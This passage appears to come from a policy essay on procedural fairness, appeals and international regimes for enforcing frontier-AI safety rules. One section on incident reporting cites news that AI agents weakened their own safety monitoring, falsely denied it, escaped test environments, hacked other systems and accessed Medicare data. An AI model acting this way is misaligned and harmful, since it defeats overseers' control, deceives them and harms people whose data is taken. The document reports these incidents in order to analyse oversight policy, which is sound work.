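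A second study asked people to choose between procedures that took different amounts of time. Delay began to clearly reduce support for a procedure between 18 and 25 months, but many people still preferred a slow process with public comments to a four-month process without any. Feinstein and Walters reasonably conclude that critics of procedure underestimate how much the public values it. But their example was pilots' retirement age, and they didn't tell participants that waiting might lead to a catastrophe.

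Both sets of experiments were about making policy. A closed hearing for a rich AI company is different from inviting the public to comment, and some people might see it as a favour to the company. Two other studies that Feinstein and Walters describe are more relevant. Jed Stiglitz found that people were more satisfied with a decision, and thought the official fairer and more honest, when the official gave reasons, particularly if a court might review them. Alexander Ruder and Neal Woods found little sign that fair procedure makes people accept food and drug rules unconditionally, but an agency could lose legitimacy by openly skipping the usual steps. An enforcement body that used emergency powers too often might lose legitimacy in the same way.

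### A few developers in a race

Frontier AI differs from nursing homes, chemical users and building contractors in ways that could either strengthen or weaken these effects. There are few leading developers, and the same officials may deal with the same executives for years. If Rorie and colleagues are right about direct contact, this is a good setting for procedural justice. Employees could also matter, because an engineer who thinks a pause order is fair may refuse to help evade it or may tell the enforcement body that a colleague is helping to evade it.

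Competition can discourage compliance even when the procedure is fair. A chief executive may respect the regulator and still fear that obeying will let a rival build the more powerful model first. Courtesy and a patient hearing don't reduce that fear, but equal treatment might, so consistency could matter more to AI companies than it did to nursing homes. A developer will find it hard to see an order as fair if a competitor with a similar model can keep operating, and part of Anthropic's complaint about the Fable 5 order was that other models could do the same things. To persuade the developer, the regulator would have to show that it was applying the same test to the developer's rivals.

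Even with only a few developers, fair treatment may not prevent every breach. Suppose there are six, each with a 90% chance of obeying a safety rule, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that at least one breaks it is 47%. If fair treatment raises each company's chance of obeying to 95%, the chance of at least one breach falls to 26%. That is a large reduction, but the remaining risk is too high if a single breach could cause a catastrophe. The body would still need inspections and the power to stop a company that refused to cooperate.

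Developers' decisions probably affect one another. If one company visibly breaks the rule and gains from it, the others have more reason to break it too. Rorie and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that penalties reassure law-abiding companies that cheating won't give their rivals an advantage. These companies may see firm enforcement against others as part of a fair system.

Fairness also matters less when compliance with an order is easy to check. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours, even though it thought the government was wrong, because everyone could see whether the model was available. A company's goodwill matters more when the enforcement body depends on the company for information, as it does with incidents inside a laboratory.

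### Reporting their own incidents

OpenAI gave governments a lot of such information in 2026. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by running programs or using websites. Four days later OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

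These disclosures show that a leading developer will sometimes publish embarrassing facts about its own systems, but not why. OpenAI may have thought it was the right thing to do, expected the incidents to leak, or hoped to influence new rules. Disclosure was slow in some cases. Most of the 19 incidents dated from May or June. In June one of the company's agents broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare data, and the government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

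The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay. But the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, which include death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent that stole people's medical records might meet this definition, but one that escaped from a test and entered another company's computers without doing much damage might not, even though the escape could be a warning of something far worse.

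The Act also may not cover tests inside a laboratory, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) says some lawyers think this exemption applies to such tests. A company in doubt will probably ask its lawyers, who may worry that a voluntary report would become evidence against it. A published list of reportable events would give companies fairer notice and fewer excuses for not reporting.

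The Commission may soon show how it treats companies that disclose their own safety incidents. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models.

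Other developers could conclude from this that it is safer not to report incidents. But the Commission can hardly ignore a serious incident because the company reported it. An investigation is not a penalty, and it can give the company a formal opportunity to explain what happened. Developers' response will depend largely on whether the Commission treats a prompt, complete report differently from a late or incomplete one.

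Companies have less reason to report incidents if they fear that doing so will lead to a sudden shutdown with no clear way to get it lifted. Suppose a company that cares only about money expects reporting an incident to cost €20 million in legal fees, delays and penalties, and hiding it to cost €200 million if the truth comes out. It will report if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 10%. If the fear of a shutdown raises the expected cost of reporting to €150 million, it will report only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 75%.

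Fair procedure can reduce what a company expects to lose by reporting an incident, without making the rules more lenient. If the company knows what evidence would justify a shutdown and how soon it would get a hearing, it has less reason to fear a long or unjustified shutdown. The enforcement body can also make hiding an incident riskier by protecting whistleblowers and inspecting laboratories.

Leniency is a separate tool from fair procedure. Since 1995 the EPA has offered smaller penalties to companies that report their own violations, as Short and colleagues note. An AI enforcement body could do the same for prompt reports, but it shouldn't promise to let the reported activity continue. If a company reports that its model can escape from a test environment, the body can reduce the fine and still order the company to stop running the model until it fixes the problem.

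## Do hearings and appeals prevent mistakes?

Fair procedure might keep an enforcement body from stopping the wrong activity, even if it doesn't improve cooperation. The accused can point out mistakes, and an appeal brings in a second decision-maker. But the accused also has reason to mislead, and the second decision-maker can be wrong too.

### A form and a factory

In 2004 an FBI agent accidentally put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, on the no-fly list by ticking the boxes on a form the wrong way round. The mistake spread to other agencies' databases, and the government revoked her visa, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

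Ibrahim sued in January 2006. The Intercept (2014) reported that in April 2013, after years of resistance, Attorney General Eric Holder declared under penalty of perjury that releasing the information she wanted could significantly harm national security. Judge William Alsup ruled in January 2014 that Ibrahim had never been a threat. Salon's *No-fly list nightmare's suspicious explanation* (2014) quotes his finding that the agent learned of his mistake only at his deposition, eight years after making it.

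Ibrahim couldn't have pointed out the error at an ordinary hearing, because she had never seen the form. The error emerged because her lawsuit forced the agent to answer questions under oath. Her lawyers Katyal and Field (2019) later argued that the government knew early on that the listing was a mistake and admitted it only after years of litigation. If so, a court was needed to make officials disclose an error they had already found.

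The correction was expensive. Ibrahim's lawyers claimed over $3.9 million in fees and costs, according to Papers, Please!'s *Plaintiff in first no-fly trial wins another appeal on attorneys’ fees* (2019). A phone call to the agent in 2005 might have corrected the mistake. An expert witness for Ibrahim also acknowledged in Just Security that the case was unusually easy once the evidence came out. An AI dispute might be about a mislabelled test file, but it is more likely to be about what a test result means.

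The owner of the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan had no chance to answer the US allegations before the factory was attacked. American cruise missiles destroyed it on 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa. US officials said that a soil sample from the site contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX, and they linked the factory to Osama bin Laden. They said at first that they knew of no ordinary medicines made there, although the factory supplied a large share of Sudan's medicines. They also didn't know that Salah Idris, a businessman, had bought it five months earlier.

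The US government froze Idris's American bank accounts. He sued, and a chemist he hired found no EMPTA in samples from the site. The government released the money in May 1999, when its reply to the lawsuit was due, but did not withdraw its claims about the factory. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that senior officials still defended their judgment, but that no independent evidence had emerged to support it.

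Before the strike, the risk of a tip-off was a reason for secrecy. That reason no longer applied afterwards, when Sudan asked the UN Security Council to send inspectors and the United States opposed the request. Even a prompt inspection would have come too late to save the factory. But if an enforcement body pauses a training run on equally doubtful evidence, a later hearing can still allow the run to resume.

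### Rival lawyers and neutral investigators

Hearings can be adversarial, where each side looks for evidence in its own favour, as in an American trial, or inquisitorial, where an official investigates for both sides.

*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) compared the two kinds of proceeding by having 104 law students act as lawyers in a stabbing case. Some had to win for a client, while others had to help the judge reach a fair decision. The students used points to buy facts, then chose which ones to show the judge. The researchers controlled how many of the facts favoured each side.

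Partisan students searched harder than neutral ones only when most of the facts were against their client. As a result, when 25% of the available facts favoured one side, about 36% of the facts that two partisan students together gave the judge favoured that side. Two neutral students kept the original balance.

A hearing or appeal could help a company that an enforcement body has stopped after one alarming test. The company will look hard for results that contradict the test. That search is useful if the first result was a fluke, but if it was accurate, the search will make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

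The most relevant pairing for AI enforcement is a partisan lawyer against a neutral one, because the enforcement body should be fair to the company, while the company's lawyers only have to win. In the experiment, this pairing always favoured the partisan's client. An even split of the facts became 60–40 in the client's favour, and a 75–25 advantage became 88–12. An enforcement body that wants balanced evidence may therefore need someone whose job is to argue for the stop. However, the study measured only which facts reached the judge, and no judge decided the case.

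In 2000 Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues tested which procedure is better at uncovering hidden facts. One party in each dispute knew something that should have lost him the case. When his opponent had no idea what it was, a referee who investigated was better at uncovering it than one who only listened. When the opponent had some hint of it, the adversarial procedure, in which the referee only listens, was better. This suggests that an enforcement body with no inside information should investigate for itself, while one with a whistleblower's report has more to gain from letting an advocate question the company.

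Economic models disagree in a similar way. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1996) found the adversarial procedure strictly better, even when the arbitrator knows as much on average as the two parties. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) found that neither procedure is always better, because the parties have more information but an ideal investigator is neutral. *Settlement Quality in Adversarial and Inquisitorial Systems* (Habib, Mavroidis and Ziegler, 2025), which models court settlements, found that the adversarial system gives better results when the two sides are evenly matched, while the inquisitorial system does better when one side has more than a moderate advantage.

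A frontier developer knows far more about its own model than most governments do and could outmatch them in a case, so these findings favour giving the decision-maker its own investigators. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about American civil courts, where banks and landlords with lawyers often face people without them. It recommends that judges draw out relevant facts themselves and that courts monitor and reduce their own error rates.

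Investigators shouldn't also decide the case. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, argues that playing an adversarial role distorts how people interpret evidence. An official who has spent a month building a case against a company may honestly read an ambiguous test as a dangerous one.

### What appeals do to 100 stop orders

*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) explains why a legal system might allow appeals instead of spending more on the first decision. The losing party often knows whether the decision was wrong. If mainly wrongly sanctioned parties appeal, judges hear few appeals, and most of those involve a mistake worth correcting.

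Suppose an enforcement body issues 100 stop orders, 20 of them wrongful. On appeal, judges overturn 70% of the wrongful orders and 10% of the sound ones.

| | No appeals | Every company appeals | Only the wrongly stopped appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful stops that remain | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| Dangerous activities released | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Total errors | 20 | 14 | 6 |

If every company appeals, the judges correct 14 wrongful stops but release 8 dangerous activities. Total errors fall from 20 to 14, but the 8 new errors may do more harm than the 14 corrections prevent. If *W* is the harm from a wrongful stop and *M* is the expected harm from releasing a dangerous activity, appeals reduce total harm only if 14*W* is larger than 8*M*, which means *M* must be less than 1.75 times *W*. If *M* is 1,000 times *W*, appeals reduce total harm only if judges release fewer than about one in 5,700 of the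 dangerous activities.

The result changes if the body acts on weaker suspicions. If 95 of the 100 orders are wrongful, the same judges correct about 66 of them and release an average of only about 0.5 dangerous activities. Appeals then reduce total harm as long as a missed danger is less than 133 times as bad as a wrongful stop. An appeal process is therefore more important for a body that stops companies more readily.

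Lawmakers can also discourage companies with weak cases from appealing by requiring a deposit that a company forfeits if it loses. Suppose overturning an order is worth $1 billion to a company. If the company knows its activity is dangerous and has a 10% chance of winning, any deposit above about $111 million makes an appeal unprofitable on average. If it knows its activity is harmless and has a 70% chance, it would still expect to gain about $667 million by appealing with a $111 million deposit.

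This only works if companies know whether their own activity is dangerous, and a frontier developer may sincerely but wrongly believe that its model is safe. A small company might also be unable to raise the deposit. The theory also depends on Shavell's assumption that appeal judges draw no conclusion from the fact that someone has appealed, which he defends in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996). If judges instead believed that only wrongly stopped companies appealed, they would overturn every order, and then dangerous companies would start appealing too.

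Appeals may also improve the first decision. Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that the threat of an appeal encourages decision-makers to avoid bad rulings, so society can benefit even when nobody appeals. But officials who expect a court to catch their mistakes might take less care.

Appeals still take time and money, and Kaplow (2015), in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, argues that a legal system should spend them on accuracy only when the consequences justify it. He compares accuracy to a medical test, whose value depends on the illness and the available treatments. He would accept many minor errors to avoid a few serious ones.

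The law has to tell judges how much risk justifies stopping a training run. Otherwise, an appeal can replace a sensible decision with a more dangerous one. Suppose an enforcement body stops a run because there is a 10% chance that it will lead to a catastrophe. A judge who asks whether catastrophe is more likely than not will overturn the order, even if the judge agrees with every fact in the file.

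### Quality checks inside an agency

An agency could try to catch its own errors before they reach a court, which would be faster than court review and keep sensitive evidence in fewer hands. The best test of this comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which mostly decides disputes over disability payments. For nearly 15 years, it randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for an extra check. When staff lawyers found a legal error, they wrote a memo so the judge could correct it before issuing the decision.

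Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, used data on nearly 600,000 cases to compare outcomes with and without the check. The check had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court overturned the board. This is strong evidence because the checked cases were chosen at random, so they should have been no easier or harder than the others.

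The board used the same programme to calculate the 91–95% accuracy rate it reported to Congress, which gave it a reason not to look too hard for errors. According to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, when the reviewers had found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court sent the case back nearly three-quarters of the time. Veterans probably appealed the weakest decisions, so this doesn't mean that three-quarters of all decisions were wrong. But SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* reports that, in the same decisions, the reviewers found defective reasoning only one-sixth as often as the court did.

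The board has since begun requiring its judges to answer the reviewers in writing. Judges rejected only 0.35% of the feedback between October 2023 and April 2024, according to the board's figures in a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. The reviewers could still be missing most of the errors, because this figure covers only the feedback they gave.

An AI enforcement body should choose reviewers who don't depend on it for their jobs and who gain nothing from a low error count. Independent review has led to many removals from the UN's terrorism list, which also suggests that outsiders find mistakes that insiders leave uncorrected. The comparison with veterans' claims has limits, since the board decided tens of thousands of cases a year and an AI body might decide ten.

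### Nobody appeals a missed danger

A company has a reason to appeal when the body stops it. If the body wrongly decides a model is safe, the developer has no reason to appeal, and the people at risk probably don't know there was a decision. Ordinary due process can therefore correct wrongful stops but not missed dangers.

Appeals can also bias the first decision. An official who wrongly stops a company may have to defend the order in court, while one who wrongly clears a company faces no review until something goes wrong. If the threat of appeal influences officials as Shavell expects, it makes them more careful about stopping companies but no more careful about clearing companies.

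A possible remedy is to let others challenge decisions not to act. Suppose the body clears 900 activities, 5 of which are dangerous. Whistleblowers and outside experts challenge 50 of these decisions, including 4 of the 5 mistakes. If reviewers uphold 70% of the justified challenges and 10% of the others, they will on average stop about 3 dangerous activities and about 5 harmless ones. That reduces total harm if missing a dangerous activity is more than about 1.6 times as bad as stopping a harmless one, which is easily true for catastrophic risks.

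American courts have been reluctant to hear such challenges. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of unapproved drugs in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that courts should normally presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law, partly because an agency has to choose how to use its limited staff. An AI enforcement body would also have limited staff, and defending every decision to drop a case would take up their time.

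Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, if an inspector finds an imminent danger and the Secretary of Labor arbitrarily refuses to seek a court order, workers at risk can ask a judge to make the Secretary seek one. An AI law could give a developer's employees a similar right. Of the people not involved in the decision, they are the most likely to know that the enforcement body has missed something. Requiring them to present specific new evidence would limit the number of cases.

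Other potential challengers have different weaknesses. Independent experts can test a public model but usually can't see one that is still in training. Rival companies have the necessary skills but also a commercial motive to slow each other down. Any outsider may also need access to closed evidence to explain why the body's decision was wrong. A security-cleared advocate for the public could read that evidence and bring the challenge.

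A state can be even harder to challenge. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty organisation's executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. That rule prevents a few allies of the accused from blocking an inspection, but no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may not want to accuse each other openly, reveal how they learned of a violation or invite an accusation in return.

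If a challenge succeeds, the reviewers could order the body to run another test or explain its decision within a week, instead of stopping the activity at once. This would burden a harmless company much less. If the danger might become irreversible during that week, the reviewers would also need the power to impose an interim order.

### Judges and technical evidence

All these calculations depend on reviewers being able to tell a sound order from a wrongful one. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a challenge to limits on lead in petrol, American judges debated whether they could do this. Judge David Bazelon thought judges without technical training were dangerously unreliable at reviewing scientific evidence and should concentrate on whether the agency had followed a good procedure. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that judges had to learn enough of the science to decide whether the agency's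 decision was rational. The court upheld the limits, although nobody could prove how much harm the lead was doing.

Both had a point, and much depends on what the judge has to decide. When Judge Lin considered whether Anthropic could alter Claude on the Pentagon's computers, she had evidence from the company that the government had failed to rebut. She would find it much harder to decide whether a model's advice gives a novice a real chance of making a virus. That requires knowledge of biology and of how tests of AI models go wrong, and the experts may disagree.

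Some courts add technical expertise. In Germany's Federal Patent Court, judges trained in science or engineering sit alongside judges trained in law. In the American litigation over silicone breast implants, a federal judge appointed a panel of four independent scientists in 1996 to examine whether implants caused diseases of the immune system. The panel found no convincing evidence that they did, but it took about two years to report. An AI panel would need members, security clearances and secure computers in place before a case began.

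Unlike most expert witnesses in other fields, such a panel could run the disputed test again, change the instructions and give the same task to older models, if the body has preserved the model. It could have done this within days for the disputed evidence behind the Fable 5 order. The body could also hide from the panel's graders which model produced each answer, so that the company's reputation wouldn't influence them.

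Repeating a test can show whether a result was a fluke, but the panel's members may still disagree about what it means outside the laboratory. The panel could report a range, such as a 2–15% chance that the model would give a novice serious help, and leave the judges to decide whether that meets the legal threshold for a stop. Choosing the members may be the hardest part, since many candidates will have worked for a leading developer, own shares in one or hope to work for one later.

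## Does fair procedure help an enforcement regime last?

A regime that corrects its mistakes might also last longer, because governments have less reason to stop applying its decisions. The UN Security Council's list of terrorism suspects is the best test of this because it began with almost no procedure and gained some after courts objected. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is a less encouraging test. Its most powerful member shut down its appeal court, even though that court gave governments far more process than most international bodies do.

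### A list without hearings

The Security Council began imposing these sanctions on the Taliban in 1999 and extended them to al-Qaeda a year later. A government proposes a name to a committee of the Council's fifteen members. If no member objects in time, every country has to freeze the person's money and refuse them entry. After the attacks of September 2001, the committee accepted many names from the United States within days, often on little evidence. It didn't warn the people it listed, and they had nowhere to appeal. To get off the list, a person needed a government to take up the case, and any committee member could block the removal.

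The risk of a tip-off justifies listing people without warning, but that risk ends once banks have frozen the listed people's money. The UN kept its practice of listing people first and telling them later. Charity & Security Network describes a 2015 resolution under which UN officials notify the person's country within three working days after publishing the name.

The UN put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets under a regulation that applied the UN's decision. He sued in the EU's courts and lost in 2005, but in September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to him. It found that the EU had violated his rights to a hearing, to effective review by a court and to his property. The judges accepted that the EU could freeze his money without warning, but objected that nearly seven years later it still hadn't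 told him why. They left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct its procedure before he could move his money.

The European Commission then got a summary of the reasons from the UN committee, let Kadi comment on it and kept the freeze. In July 2013 the court ruled against the EU again. It said judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has a factual basis, if necessary by looking at closed evidence. Each allegation against Kadi was either too vague or had no evidence to counter his detailed answers.

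The court said it was reviewing only the EU's measure, not the UN's decision, but its ruling left European governments with two incompatible duties. The UN Charter required them to freeze the money of everyone on the list, and EU law forbade them to enforce a freeze that the court had annulled. If other people on the list had won in the same way, they could have used banks throughout the EU despite the UN sanctions.

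Judges elsewhere had similar objections. In 2009 a Canadian federal judge compared the situation of Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian on the list who was stranded in Sudan, to that of the accused man in Kafka's *The Trial*. In January 2010 the UK Supreme Court quashed a key part of the British order that applied the list, because people on the list had no effective way to challenge their listing.

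The threat to the regime came from these governments' own courts. None of the governments wanted to leave, and most were keen to cut off al-Qaeda's money. An international AI body could face the same problem if it relied on national authorities to carry out its orders against companies, since a company could challenge the national measure in domestic courts.

### How the Ombudsperson works

In December 2009 the Security Council created an independent Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. The resolution mentioned legal challenges to the sanctions, but Switzerland, Germany and Sweden had already been pressing for fairer procedures before the 2008 judgment.

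A request goes through four stages. The dates below come from Yassine Chekkouri's case, as recorded in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (Malanjum, 2024). Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, was the Ombudsperson at the time.

1. *Gathering information.* The Ombudsperson sends the request to the committee and asks the relevant governments for evidence. This began on 23 June 2023 and took six months.
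2. *Dialogue.* The Ombudsperson puts the case to the person, usually in an interview, and hears the answers. The rules allow two months, which the Ombudsperson can extend to four. Chekkouri's case took the full four.
3. *Report.* The Ombudsperson recommends keeping or removing the name, depending on whether there is now a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. The committee received this report in April 2024 and discussed it with Malanjum on 21 June.
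4. *Decision.* The committee removed Chekkouri on 23 August 2024, fourteen months after the process began.

The sanctions stay in force throughout, so this is a later hearing with no automatic stay.

At first the Ombudsperson could only set out the arguments, and a single committee member could keep a name on the list. The Security Council reversed that rule in 2011. If the Ombudsperson now recommends removal, the name comes off sixty days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree to keep it or one of them has the matter referred to the Council. A permanent member could use its veto there, so a powerful government can still resist. According to the United Nations, however, nobody had overturned a recommendation by spring 2024.

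Kadi himself left the list through this process in October 2012, nine months before his final victory in the EU court.

The latest totals come from Malanjum (2025), in *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025*, his following half-yearly report. By then his office had accepted 112 requests, and 105 had gone through the whole process to a decision. Earlier figures from the United Nations (2018) make it possible to see how the results changed:

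| Period | Removed | Refused | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to August 2018 | 57 | 17 | 77% |
| August 2018 to March 2025 | 15 | 16 | 48% |
| Total | 72 | 33 | 69% |

Independent review clearly changed many outcomes. But 69% isn't the list's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to apply, and some removals reflect a change in the person's life since the listing. The share may have fallen because the weakest listings from 2001 and 2002 have already been removed, or because later Ombudspersons have been stricter, but we can't tell which from the totals.

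Governments can also have names removed without a finding by the Ombudsperson. Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026) reproduces a UN announcement that the committee had removed three men from its list at the request of the state that had proposed listing them. Their entries described them as leaders of, or a fundraiser for, the Al-Nusrah Front, a Syrian armed group that is also no longer on the list.

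### What critics still object to

Ombudsperson Malanjum writes that a person "has not been accorded due process at the time of his listing". His own assessment considers only whether the evidence justifies a listing now, so someone wrongly listed for ten years can get off the list without anyone ruling that the listing was a mistake.

The office also depends on governments for evidence. It has 22 standing arrangements for seeing classified information, but in the two cases it completed between March and September 2024, seven states never replied to its requests. Since June 2024 the person has received the full report instead of a summary, with only security-sensitive passages removed, but the public still can't read it. Malanjum suggested publishing redacted reports on people who had been cleared, though he recognised that governments might then share less information with him.

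His sharpest complaints concern independence. The office's staff work within the UN Secretariat, and he says the arrangements so far don't solve the underlying structural problem. The office has no deputy to protect the staff when the post is empty, as it was for almost a year in 2017 and 2018. He also had to tell governments not to "influence or coax" him towards a result.

The UN's cash shortage also kept Malanjum from travelling to an in-person interview in time, and the committee had to give him two extra months. He regards such interviews as critical for judging whether someone is credible. In March 2025 he resigned with effect from October, and had to explain to a person whose request he had just accepted how this would affect the case.

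In 2013, two years after the Security Council had strengthened the Ombudsperson, the EU court held that the UN procedure still didn't provide effective judicial protection. So people on the list can still challenge the European measures in court.

Even so, the regime has lasted. European countries still apply the list, and in June 2024 the Council renewed the Ombudsperson's mandate for another three years. It is hard to say how much the Ombudsperson helped, because the EU also changed its own procedure. It now sends people the reasons for their listing and considers their comments, and that might have been enough on its own. The evidence that the regime needed some kind of hearing is much stronger, since the courts had shown that they would annul freezes without one.

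### The court that the United States shut down

Under the trade rules in force before 1995, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. The WTO made rulings binding unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject them. The Security Council adopted much the same rule for the Ombudsperson sixteen years later. The WTO also added an Appellate Body of seven judges to hear appeals on points of law.

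Appointing those judges still required everyone's consent. The Obama administration blocked one judge's reappointment in 2016, and from 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. By 11 December 2019 only one judge remained, and an appeal needs three.

The Office of the US Trade Representative gave its reasons in *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020). Its procedural complaints were that the judges missed their 90-day deadline, finished cases after their terms had expired, and treated their earlier rulings as precedent. The more serious complaint was that they had invented obligations the United States never accepted.

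The longest dispute was about "zeroing", a way of calculating duties on goods that a company sells abroad for less than at home. Suppose the company makes one sale at $10 below its home price and another at $10 above. On average, it hasn't undercut its home price. An official who uses zeroing counts the second sale as zero instead of letting it offset the first, and finds that the company undercut its home price by an average of $5. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against this method. American officials replied that the treaty didn't mention it, and that negotiators had agreed to leave such choices to national authorities.

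As the court's defenders say, judges have to decide the cases they get, even when negotiators left the text vague. But WTO members had no practical way to correct a reading they disliked. Although a three-quarters majority could in theory adopt a different interpretation, members make almost all decisions by consensus. A government that had lost for good on an important point could either accept the result or attack the court.

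Any country that loses the first stage of a WTO dispute can now appeal to a court with no judges, which keeps the ruling from becoming binding. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after the EU won a case against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. The right to appeal was supposed to correct mistakes, but it became a way to stall indefinitely. The EU, China and others set up a substitute in 2020, but it binds only those who join, and the United States did not join.

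The contrast with the Ombudsperson is evidence against the simple claim that more process makes a regime more durable. Removing a businessman from a sanctions list does a powerful government little harm beyond some embarrassment. The Appellate Body told governments to change laws that their own industries had fought for, and each ruling influenced the next. The United States might have resented those defeats no matter who had ruled against it, and its wider turn against free trade also played a part. But it had already blocked an Appellate Body member's reappointment in 2016, before Trump took office, which suggests that the complaint wasn't only his.

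### Why states obey

In *The Power of Legitimacy among Nations* (1990), the international lawyer Thomas Franck asked why states usually follow international rules when nobody can force them to. He argued that a rule exerts a "compliance pull" if states believe it came about and operates through a proper process. He identified four sources of this pull: the rule is clear, it carries recognised signs of authority, it treats like cases alike, and it fits into the wider system of rules about how to make rules. Franck would have expected trouble from the early terrorism list, which did badly on clarity and on treating like cases alike. Anyone could be listed for being "associated with" al-Qaeda, on evidence nobody had to show.

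In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes also argued that states rarely set out to cheat on treaties, since they negotiated the terms and joined voluntarily. In their view, most violations happen because the text is ambiguous, the government can't do what it promised, or change takes longer than expected. They considered sanctions a poor remedy for these problems and expensive for the countries that impose them. They preferred to ask the state to explain itself, settle what the treaty means, and help it comply, which makes hearings a large part of enforcement.

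George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance with treaties was generally high, but suspected that this was because most treaties required little. They measured a treaty's depth by how much it changes what states would have done without it. Members of a deep treaty have more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment.

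A state that cares only about its own gains will comply if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by what the other members' response would cost it, exceeds what it would gain by cheating. If the chance of detection is 50% and cheating is worth $1 billion, the response must cost the state slightly more than $2 billion. If cheating is worth $200 billion, the response must cost it more than $400 billion. An agreement that stops countries from building the most powerful AI they can would require them to give up about as much as any treaty does, so deterring cheating would require a severe response.

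Downs and his colleagues have the better argument for such an agreement, but fair procedure is more compatible with their argument than it first appears. Suppose sanctions would cost a cheating state $300 billion if half of its trading partners joined in, and $600 billion if all of them did. At a 50% chance of detection, the expected losses are $150 billion and $300 billion, so only the second outweighs a $200 billion gain from cheating. Countries with no stake in the quarrel will give up trade more readily if they trust the finding of guilt. A fair hearing might therefore help deter cheating by persuading other countries to join the sanctions, even if it does little to persuade the accused state.

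### What citizens think of international bodies

Public opinion could also affect whether a government stays in a regime. *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), by Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg, used a survey experiment to test what makes people regard such organisations as legitimate. The survey ran in four countries in different parts of the world and covered organisations that deal with the economy, security and climate change. Participants read descriptions that varied at random in the organisation's procedure and performance. The procedural features included whether decision-making was open to those affected, used expertise or was impartial. The performance features included whether the organisation solved problems effectively or shared benefits fairly.

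People had more confidence in an organisation with good procedures and also in one that got good results, so both sides of the old debate about procedure and performance were partly right. An AI body with exemplary hearings could still lose support if it missed an obvious danger.

In *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (2021), Dellmuth and Tallberg reported experiments in Britain, Germany and the United States. Criticism of international organisations changed people's opinions more than praise did, and national governments and campaign groups were more persuasive than the organisations themselves. A government that loses even a fair hearing can therefore call it a sham, and its citizens may well believe the government over the body that held the hearing.

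The participants in these experiments were ordinary citizens, who don't decide whether to leave a treaty. The experiments can't show what a government will do when it thinks its security is at stake, and neither can the research on how individuals and companies respond to fair treatment.

### An agreement that a few states could end

The terrorism list is weak evidence of how a state would react to a verdict against itself. Individuals and private organisations use the Ombudsperson, and a government can't opt out of the Security Council's binding sanctions while it belongs to the UN. The list could also survive poor cooperation from a few countries, whereas an AI agreement might collapse if either the United States or China left, because the one that stayed would fear that the other was pulling ahead.

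The WTO is a closer comparison, since governments there lost cases and had to decide what to do next. For more than twenty years, the United States usually changed its rules when it lost, though sometimes slowly. When it turned against the WTO's court, it stayed in the organisation but disabled the court by blocking the appointment of judges. A member could do the same under an AI treaty if it could veto the appointment of judges or inspectors. Letting them serve until a successor takes over would help, provided the treaty clearly allowed it. The United States objected when WTO judges did something similar under rules the judges had written themselves.

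The judges on an AI panel could have a narrower job. Whether a country trained a model with more computing power than the treaty allows is mostly a question of fact and doesn't require much new law. But developers will find methods the drafters didn't foresee, and someone will have to decide whether the limits cover them. If the members can't agree on amendments, the panel will end up making the rules, as the Appellate Body did.

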